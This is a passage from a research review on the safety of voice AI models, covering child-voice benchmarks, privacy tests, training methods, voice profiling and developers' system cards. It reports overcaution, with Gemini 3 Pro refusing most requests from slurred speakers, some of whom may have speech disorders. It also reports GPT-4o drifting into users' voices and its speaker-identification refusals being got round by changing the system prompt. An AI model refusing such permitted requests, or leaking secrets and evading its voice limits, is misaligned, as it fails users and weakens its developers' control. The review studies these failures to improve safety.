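Models do not seem to be more careful with children when the words themselves are harmful, either. In *Safety for Whom?* (October 2026), Han, Jeon and colleagues synthesised about 290 harmful requests that someone wearing camera glasses might make, each in five voices. Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe answers to between 68.3% and 72.1% of them, depending on the voice. The differences between child and adult voices could be due to chance, although a sample this size could miss a small real difference. When the speaker would be the one harmed, the model gave unsafe answers to each of the two child voices 80.6% of the time.

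### Keeping one user's secret from another

On a shared home speaker, the same question can be harmless from one person and intrusive from another. For example, one member of a household might mention a medical appointment, and someone else might ask about it hours later. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,107 synthetic recordings in English and Chinese to test whether a model reveals private information. In the easiest version, the first person tells the model to share the information with nobody. In the next, they say to keep it "between us", so the model should tell only them. In the hardest, they give no instruction, and the model has to recognise that the information is private.

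The table gives the share of correct decisions in English. Guessing would score about 50% in the last two columns.

| | Share with nobody (%) | Between us (%) | No instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text with speaker labels | 97.3 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, audio | 79.9 | 66.1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | 81.4 | 76.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
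| Kimi-Audio | 73.0 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 88.1 | 83.9 | 77.6 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash evidently recognizes what counts as a secret well enough but often fails to connect the secret with a voice. With labels showing who was speaking, it lost only three points when the instruction was removed, and it scored 85.2% in the hardest version. With audio, it scored 55.5%. These figures are evidence against the paper's conclusion that the main barrier is common sense about what is private, rather than the processing of voices.

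The fine-tuned model learned from more than 4,000 hours of synthetic conversations about secrets, mixed with over 1,500 hours of general tasks such as transcription. With this mix, word errors on clean audiobook speech went from 1.28% to 1.23%, and a broad score for audio understanding fell from 63.3% to 62.6%. Leaving out the general tasks raised word errors to 6.02%. When someone with a similar voice asked for the secret, accuracy in the "between us" version fell from 83.9% to 77.5%.

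Newer models still make this mistake. VoxSafeBench found that Gemini 3 Pro, tested on recordings by 18 volunteers, made the right decision 77.2% of the time in English and told the secret to the wrong person in about 36% of attempts.

### Training the layers where the voice fades

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models adjust their answers to the speaker, as does ParaS2S, which trained a model to respond to tone. The researchers first looked for the point at which Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio lose information about the voice.

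Both models have 28 layers. At each layer, the researchers averaged the internal vectors for a recording and trained a simple classifier to predict the speaker's age group, gender or emotion from the average. These classifiers worked well on layers 0 to 6, but from layer 7 their accuracy fell towards chance. The accuracy of a classifier for what the speaker wanted, such as lights on or lights off, jumped at layer 7 and declined after layer 14.

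The researchers then put a spoken statement of age before the same question. The vectors for "I'm six years old" and "I'm thirty years old" moved apart between layers 7 and 14. Without the statement, the vectors for a child's and an adult's recording of the question became more alike over those layers. The models can evidently use age when the speaker states it, but information about the speaker's voice fades as the models work out what a request means.

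The remedy is to train only layers 0 to 14, using LoRA adapters, so that voice and meaning meet earlier. An extra classifier at layer 14 has to identify which kind of cue matters for the question and what the speaker's voice indicates. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + 0.5\,(L_{\text{kind of cue}} + L_{\text{speaker}})$$

The developers discard the classifier after training. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,500 questions each for age, gender and emotion. The right answer to each question depends on that trait of the speaker, but the wording doesn't reveal it. Each question became two recordings in contrasting voices, 9,000 in all, and GPT-4.1 wrote a suitable answer for each recording. Training took about 70 minutes on two GPUs.

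To test child safety, the researchers wrote 70 questions, ten on each of seven dangers: electricity, kitchens, heights, fire, pets, medicines and chemicals. One asks how to cut a carrot into bunnies with a knife. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni gave a child an age-appropriate answer to 5 of the 70 questions and Kimi-Audio to 3. After training, they did so for 68 and 69 respectively, although none of the questions was in the training data. Helpfulness on VoiceBench fell slightly, from 73.4 to 72.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 76.9 to 76.1 for Kimi-Audio. Training all 28 layers instead reduced helpfulness more and was less effective for age-related safety.

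The models did not simply start treating everyone as a child. The full age test includes adults asking the same questions, and Qwen2.5-Omni's scores on it imply that only about 3% of its answers suited the wrong age group.

The main weakness is that the training and test recordings apparently use the same 11 synthetic children's voices, so the models may partly have learned to recognise those particular voices. Yang and colleagues tested new voices only for gender. On those voices, Kimi-Audio's rate of suitable answers fell from 96.5% to 68.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni did much better, at 92.0%. Nobody has shown that either model would recognise a real young child speaking over background noise.

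### ParaBridge: learning from a reminder

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, use no example answers. They noticed that a short instruction to attend to how the speaker sounds made Qwen3-Omni with reasoning act on cues more often. They then trained the model to behave as though it always had the instruction:

1. The model hears a recording and answers without the reminder.
2. The same model, now with the reminder, reads along that answer. At every position it gives a probability for each possible next token.
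3. Training moves the probabilities without the reminder towards those with it.

The loss at each position is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities, p and q, with their average m:

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12\sum p\log\frac{p}{m} + \tfrac12\sum q\log\frac{q}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

Suppose a child has asked about the stove and there are only two possible first words, "Turn" and "Ask", as in "Ask a grown-up". Without the reminder, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With the reminder, they are 0.4 and 0.6. The loss is then about 0.15, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Every word of an answer provides a signal like this, whereas GRPO gets one score for the whole answer.

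The researchers trained the model on 1,000 recordings in which a child was either speaking or audible behind an adult. The table gives the share of VoxSafeBench items on which the model acted on the cue. In the last task, the model only has to say whether a scene with sexual or other unsuitable sounds is acceptable.

| | Original (%) | Original with reminder (%) | ParaBridge, no reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
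| Child in the background | 0.0 | 45.8 | 58.6 |
| Child's voice | 6.1 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
| Angry voice | 0.0 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Slurred speech | 8.0 | 13.2 | 14.9 |
| Extremist or sexual audio to be broadcast | 18.3 | 13.0 | 21.5 |
| Unsuitable scene | 55.5 | 55.5 | 73.0 |
| Average | 14.6 | 29.0 | 40.3 |

Training helped less with the stove and the drive home than the average suggests. The trained model still ignored the cue or gave an unusable answer for more than 80% of child voices and 85% of slurred ones. This follows from the method, since the model learns only from the reminder, which barely helped with those two cues. When two harmless turns came first, the trained model acted on a child's voice in only 8.6% of cases and on a child in the background in 7.2%.

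ParaBridge avoided indiscriminate caution. When the researchers replaced the child's voice with an adult's, the model gave a false alarm on 2.75% of requests, compared with 5.5% for the original model when given the reminder. Overall scores for audio understanding, spoken assistance and scientific reasoning stayed within 0.4 points of the original model's. Scores on some individual tests fell by more, including recognition of everyday sounds (from 46.0% to 41.5%) and a set of spoken science questions (from 65.0% to 60.7%).

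Results from the two methods seem to conflict on where the problem lies. ParaBridge noticeably changed the model's internal vectors only in the last two of 48 layers, while Yang and colleagues got the best results from training the first half of the layers. But the models differ, including in how much information about the voice survives, and training the later layers can work if they still carry the cue. When Yang and colleagues trained only layers 15 to 27, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.745 on age, where 1 means always right, but Kimi-Audio scored only 0.025.

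### Is this profiling?

All these methods teach a model to draw conclusions about a person from their voice. Someone who asks for directions has not agreed to have their age, sobriety or health assessed, and can't easily change their voice to avoid it. The same skill can also be used to infer other personal traits. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to guess such traits from more than 22,000 clips of real speakers, mostly public lecturers. Most of the open models almost never refused, and they guessed gender correctly 93% of the time on average. Qwen3-Omni-Flash guessed the speaker's income bracket correctly 61% of the time.

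Other guesses were no better than chance. When VoxSafeBench reused some of these clips, the eight models it tested were right about the speaker's health in 42% to 49% of their answers, compared with 50% for random guessing. None refused more than 11% of the health questions. A model that guesses health this badly can't be relied on to tell why someone is slurring. VoxSafeBench's recognition question for slurred speech has only two options, that the speaker sounds more drunk or more sober, so a model can't answer that the speaker sounds ill.

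The mistakes may also affect some groups of speakers more than others. In another VoxSafeBench test, two speakers say the same words in different accents, and the model must choose which is more likely to be smuggling explosives. Gemini 3 Flash made the stereotyped choice more often than the opposite one, by 63 percentage points in Chinese and 15 in English. The question pushes the model to choose, and allowing a neutral answer reduced the average bias across such tests. Still, training a model to pay more attention to voices could strengthen its stereotyping along with more useful habits. Yang and colleagues include training questions meant to be answered differently for men and women, and they acknowledge that a voice may not match the gender a person identifies with.

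The counterargument is that ignoring the voice can also cause harm, because a model that treats every speaker as a sober adult is wrong about the people who most need protection. A model can also infer a speaker's age without acting on it. Qwen3-Omni recognised children perfectly well but still gave them instructions meant for adults. GPT-4o-Audio refused to guess speakers' traits in 45% of cases, far more often than any other model in VoxSafeBench, and it was also the model that never adjusted its answer to a child.

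The reply is stronger for the child at the stove. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask how to light a stove are children. At ParaBridge's rates, the model would catch about 9 of the children, give the other 41 the steps, and wrongly caution about 26 adults. An adult with a high voice may find this patronising, especially if it keeps happening, but can correct the model in a sentence. The model can also ask whether a grown-up is there, which doesn't require an exact age or a stored profile.

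The objection is much stronger against refusing directions to someone with slurred speech. Stroke, Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy can all cause slurring. If ten drunk people and ten sober people with a speech disorder ask for a route, a model that detects slurring perfectly and refuses everyone who slurs will be wrong half the time. Better audio perception won't help if the two groups sound alike, and the sober ten will be refused every time they ask. But a drunk driver may kill someone else, so doing nothing is also hard to defend. A sensible compromise is to give the route and offer a taxi in case the speaker has been drinking. VoxSafeBench accepts a warning followed by an answer if the response names the cue, but Gemini 3 Pro refused 56% of the slurred requests in English and warned without refusing in 15%. The benchmark includes no sober speakers with a speech disorder, so a model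 could raise its score by refusing everyone who slurs.

In the bystander case, the model only needs to notice that someone else is present, and a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary question. Gemini 3 Pro mostly warned and then answered, which may be the wrong order if the user has no chance to reply in between. The warning's wording also matters because the model speaks aloud. "Someone may be able to hear us. Shall I go on?" protects the user, but "Are you sure you want to discuss your HIV test now?" reveals what the user wanted to hide. VoxSafeBench's published rules would give both warnings the same credit if both mention the bystander.

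## Harms in the voice the model produces, and what companies report

A calendar assistant can helpfully tell a parent, "Your daughter leaves school at three," but the same words in a slow, low growl sound like a kidnapper's threat. A safety test based only on transcripts will pass both versions because the words are identical.

Several harms come from how an answer sounds rather than what it says. A model can imitate a real person's voice, for example to pose as a manager and get an employee to transfer money. It can drift into the user's voice without being asked. It can say neutral words in a threatening or sexual tone, or speak in a way that makes lonely people depend on it. A model that takes speech input may also identify a speaker from their voice alone, or guess traits such as religion or intelligence. These answers appear in the transcript, but a reader can't tell whether the model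 recognised the voice or the speaker had just given their name.

### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a developer's report on the model's dangers and safeguards, was the first detailed public account of these risks. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT's voice mode, so the card is mainly of historical interest, but few later documents give as many figures about voices. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for problems in the model from March to June 2024.

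OpenAI dealt with some risks by post-training and with others by restricting or checking what the model produced.

| Risk | Post-training | Fixed voices and classifiers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Example answers in the chosen voice | Preset voices only; a classifier stops any other voice | Classifier caught 100% of meaningful deviations |
| Naming a speaker from the voice | Refuse, but identify famous quotations | – | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, correct answers from 70% to 83% |
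| Guessing personal traits | Refuse some questions, hedge on others | – | Correct behaviour rose from 60% to 84% |
| Harmful requests | Refusals learned for text | Moderation of transcripts of requests and answers | Safe answers: 95% in text, 93% in audio |
| Erotic or violent speech | – | Moderation of a transcript of the request | No figure |
| Emotional reliance | – | – | No figure; further study planned |

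In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI had trained it on examples that each contained a voice sample in the system message (the developer's instructions to the model) and an ideal answer in that voice. This teaches a model to speak in whatever voice the system message supplies, but doesn't make it unable to use other voices. Since the model's input also includes the user's voice, the model probably copied that instead of the sample in the system message.

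OpenAI therefore added a classifier that checks the output as the model generates it and stops the output if the voice is not the chosen preset. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms were correct in English and 95% in other languages.

The share of correct alarms depends on how many of the test conversations contain a wrong voice, and OpenAI doesn't give that number. Suppose half of 1,000 test conversations did. The classifier would stop all 500 of those and about 21 of the 500 normal ones, or 4.2%. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the same classifier would stop about 42 normal conversations for each one it stopped correctly. That estimate would be lower if wrong voices made up less than half of the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary in languages other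 than English.

OpenAI relied on training alone to stop GPT-4o from identifying people by their voices. The model was supposed to name Abraham Lincoln if someone recited "four score and seven years ago", because the words identify him, but to refuse to name a celebrity who was saying something ordinary. Failures to refuse fell from 17% to 2% of the test cases. The deployed model still handled about one in six legitimate requests wrongly.

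Outside researchers found the refusals less dependable. *The Model Hears You* (March 2025) describes a test of GPT-4o with recordings from YouTube videos released after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The researchers tried five system prompts, took the majority answer, and found that GPT-4o mostly complied with requests to identify the speaker. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), the model refused nearly every request to classify a speaker's age or gender, but it tended to refuse one of two essentially equivalent speaker-verification tasks and answer the other. OpenAI's 98% may well be accurate for its own test prompts, but refusal evidently depended on the framing of the request.

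OpenAI wanted the model to refuse questions about traits a voice can't establish, such as race, occupation, political views or intelligence. For traits that can plausibly be heard, such as accent or nationality, it wanted a cautious answer, such as "they sound like they have a British accent." The rise from 60% to 84% covers both kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were improper guesses or needless refusals.

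OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on a wide range of voices so that it would treat all users alike. Tests with 27 English-speaking voices from many countries showed no difference in how it refused or complied. Equal treatment is good for people with unfamiliar accents, but it works against adapting answers to the speaker, as a model should when a child asks about a stove.

The safeguards were weakest for how the model spoke, as opposed to what it said. OpenAI decided to restrict erotic and violent speech because it judged that hearing such words might affect people more than reading them. But the filter checked a transcript of the user's request, and a request to read the weather forecast in a breathier voice contains no erotic words to detect. Most of OpenAI's own safety tests also missed how the model spoke, because evaluators scored the text of the answer and judged the audio only when necessary,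 as for voice imitation. The test questions were mostly synthetic speech, although testers had noticed that background noise, echoes and interruptions could weaken the model's safety behaviour.

OpenAI noticed early users saying things like "This is our last day together" to the model, a possible sign of emotional reliance, but had no remedy. It also measured the voice's effect on political opinions among more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as much as talking with a person, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. This was reassuring about propaganda in 2024, but attachment may take much longer to form than one conversation.

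### What developers report about current models

OpenAI released its current generation of voice models, the full-duplex GPT-Live, in July 2026. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained it to respond safely, using the same infrastructure as for its flagship models. GPT-Live can also pass difficult work to one of those models, and the result then reflects that model's safety training.

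OpenAI built two new sets of tests. One uses recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and the other uses difficult prompts written from the company's safety policies and converted to speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| | Real users: old model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
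|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The gain for illicit behaviour is large in both tests. Part of it may come from OpenAI building the tests around cases that the old models handled badly. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would also score better. The scores therefore can't show how often either model gives an unsafe answer in everyday use, as OpenAI points out.

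The two tests gave different results for emotional reliance. GPT-Live-1 improved by 19 points on synthetic prompts and fell by 6 on real ones. The drop is not statistically significant, but a 19-point gain on synthetic prompts with no sign of a gain on real ones is a poor result. The mental health results differ in a similar way, with a gain of 27 points in one test and none in the other. OpenAI attributes the differences to real users' prompts, which tend to have longer histories and more ambiguity. Dependence develops over long histories, so the test with real users deserves more weight here.

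OpenAI does not make clear whether evaluators heard the answers or read them. For the real recordings, it describes transcribing the audio, generating a response and judging that response. If the evaluators read text, even the emotional reliance score covers only the model's words, and a seductive or pleading tone would not have lowered it.

Human testers also tried to get unsafe responses from GPT-Live with the live safeguards switched off, so their findings reflect the model's training. They covered impersonation, speaker identification, sensitive traits, childlike voices and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the model already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, and that the company concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It publishes no rates for any of these areas. The 2024 card gave error rates for the voice classifier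 and for speaker identification, whereas the 2026 card has better tests of spoken requests but no figures on the voice the model produces.

GPT-Live-1.1 replaced GPT-Live-1 within a few months. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Russian-language news report, describes better-sounding speech and better pronunciation in several languages. It also reports that OpenAI found the new version less safe in four areas (sensitive content, mental health, emotional dependence and violence) and intends to find out why. The report does not show that the work on sound caused the decline.

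Google publishes much less about speech in particular. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card from March, gives scores to a tenth of a percentage point on three tests of spoken ability. It describes human and automated safety evaluations in general terms, without results, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and mitigations. Its six content policies cover subjects such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous medical advice, but none concerns imitating a voice or fostering dependence.

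Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), an August card for a group of later audio models, does describe faults in the voice. The translation model's voice can shift after a long pause, and the model can get stuck on one voice when several people talk in quick succession. Google lists these faults as product limitations, not under safety. In a translated business call, however, a model stuck on one voice could make an offer seem to come from the wrong person.

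Amazon also treats a changing voice as a matter of quality. In its May 2026 release notes for Nova 2 Sonic, Amazon reports that it cut "speaker drift" by 52% on internal customer-service data. It doesn't give the starting rate, so drift could have fallen from 10% of calls to about 5%, or from one call in a thousand to about one in two thousand. The opening pages of Amazon's reports cover safety only in general terms. Amazon commits to safety, fairness and transparency in training the first Nova Sonic, and mentions built-in safety measures for the whole Nova 2 family. It refers readers to a separate service card for details of how it developed Nova 2 Sonic.

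VoxSafeBench and RedVox include independent tests of whether open models such as Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni refuse harmful requests, but these tests score only text, so they can't show whether the voice is safe. Savoldi and colleagues found that most models that accept speech come with no documented safety tests.

### When a closer copy counts as progress

Whether training a model to speak better also makes its voice safer depends on whose voice it learns to match. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually reward a model for sounding like a short sample of any speaker's voice. SpeechAlign, for example, counted a closer likeness to a three-second sample as an improvement. The same improvement would help a fraudster impersonate someone from three seconds of their voicemail greeting.

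The reward in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* illustrates the problem. Even when every word is right, a closer copy of the sample earns a higher reward, up to a cap. Consent is not an input, so the reward is calculated the same way whether the sample came from a paid actor or from a stranger who never agreed.

Training can even push a copied voice's likeness score above that of real recordings, as it did in the experiments by Tian and colleagues. A security check that relied on the same kind of score would, on average, have rated the copy higher than the real person. Some of that difference may reflect quirks of the scoring network, but a bank that uses a similar network would have the same quirks in its check.

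For a spoken dialogue model with one approved voice, however, rewarding likeness to that voice also makes the model less likely to slip into the user's. Amazon's work on drift therefore helps with safety as well as speech quality, regardless of how the release notes describe it. This may also be why OpenAI's testers had so little trouble with impersonation in GPT-Live, since a model that keeps to its own voice already does most of what the safety rule requires.

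The ability to copy voices can survive such training, though. GPT-4o learned to take its voice from a sample in the system message, and OpenAI kept it to approved voices by controlling that message. Anyone who could change the sample might have obtained a different voice. To remove the ability itself, a developer would have to train the model on very few voices, and would probably lose some of the variety that makes synthetic speech sound natural.

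### Training or filtering

An output filter suits the rule about approved voices because the audio either matches the approved voice or doesn't, regardless of the words spoken or how someone asked for them. Training can make drift from that voice rare, but it can't guarantee that a model which samples its output at random will never drift. Combining the two helps because the developer of a model that rarely drifts can use a less sensitive filter, which interrupts fewer normal conversations. A filter that works during the conversation still needs to process some of the wrong voice before it can stop it.

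This protection weakens when the company no longer chooses the voices. In July 2026, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT Live, A Smarter Voice Upgrade For ChatGPT* reported that GPT-Live's voices were fixed and could not imitate real people. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced custom voices for developers who build on the model. A classifier can check that the output matches a custom voice, but not that the voice's owner gave permission. Someone has to confirm that before the voice is used.

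Watermarks help identify generated audio after it has been made. Google's launch post *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reports that the company marks all of the model's audio with SynthID, an inaudible signal that software can detect. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced the same kind of mark for supported GPT-Live audio from the end of July, along with a public tool for checking files. This helps a journalist who receives a suspicious recording, but does little for a grandmother on the phone with someone who sounds like her grandson, because she has no file to check and no reason to look for one.

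Anyone who runs an open model can switch the filter off. Safety training is part of the weights, but further training can change it. Roh and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and someone who wants to clone a voice would not use only harmless data. For open models, the most important decision is probably whether to release the ability to copy voices at all.

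Naming speakers and guessing their traits are harder to filter. The answer comes in the approved voice and may consist of a single ordinary name. A filter that blocked every name would also stop the model from attributing a quotation to Lincoln. A better filter would also need the user's audio and would have to determine whether the model got the name from the speaker's words or voice. Training suits this problem better because the model can learn the distinction from examples, but GPT-4o shows that a different system prompt can easily get around that training.

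A third option is to withhold the speaker's voice from the model. The full title of *The Model Hears You* calls on developers to consider the principle of least privilege, a rule in computer security that a program should get only the access it needs. A banking assistant that needs only the words could work from a transcript. It could still be told who is speaking, but no prompt could make it recognise a stranger by voice. It would also miss everything else a voice conveys, including that the caller is a child or is crying. That is a good trade for a bank's balance line but a terrible one for a crisis line.

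Neither training nor filtering yet works well against a threatening or sexual delivery. A filter on the transcript can't detect how the words are spoken. OpenAI checks GPT-Live's inputs and outputs during the conversation but does not specify whether those checks analyze tone. A filter that analyzed tone would also need context, since the wolf in a bedtime story should sound menacing. In Chen and colleagues' WavAlign tests, AI judges were very unreliable at ranking similar answers by sound, so their rankings are a poor basis for training a model's delivery. Filtering is an easier task because it only requires catching extreme cases, not ranking eight ordinary readings.

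Preference pairs could help here if people chose between the versions. A developer could have the model say "Your daughter leaves school at three" in ten ways and ask listeners which versions would frighten them. Training on pairs with identical words would affect only the delivery, as when Arora and colleagues used such pairs for sound quality. The developer would also need to include stories and plays in the examples, or the model might become unable to sound menacing when it should.

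A filter that judges one answer at a time is almost useless against users' dependence on a model, because the same answer can be harmless once and harmful when repeated. "I'm always here if you want to talk" is kind in a single conversation but may be part of a problem after six months of nightly ones. GPT-Live's live safeguards can steer an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. Ending it is drastic for someone in distress, so a model that has learned to respond well is much better than one that a filter has to cut off.

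But training for natural conversation may lead a few users to prefer a model to people, who interrupt, get bored and aren't always available. Most users will simply find the model pleasant to talk to. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* describes how the model murmurs "mhmm" and "yeah" while a person talks, sounds that people use to show they care about what someone is saying. ETV Bharat reports that testers preferred GPT-Live's conversational flow to that of the old voice mode.

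HotHardware also reports that OpenAI plans to keep monitoring emotional reliance after launch. The most informative study would change only the voice. For several weeks, one group would talk to a model with a warm, responsive speaking manner and another to the same model with a plainer one, with both versions drawing on the same written answers. If the first group began to see less of their friends than the second group did, the voice would have to be the cause, and a test of transcripts could not have detected the effect.
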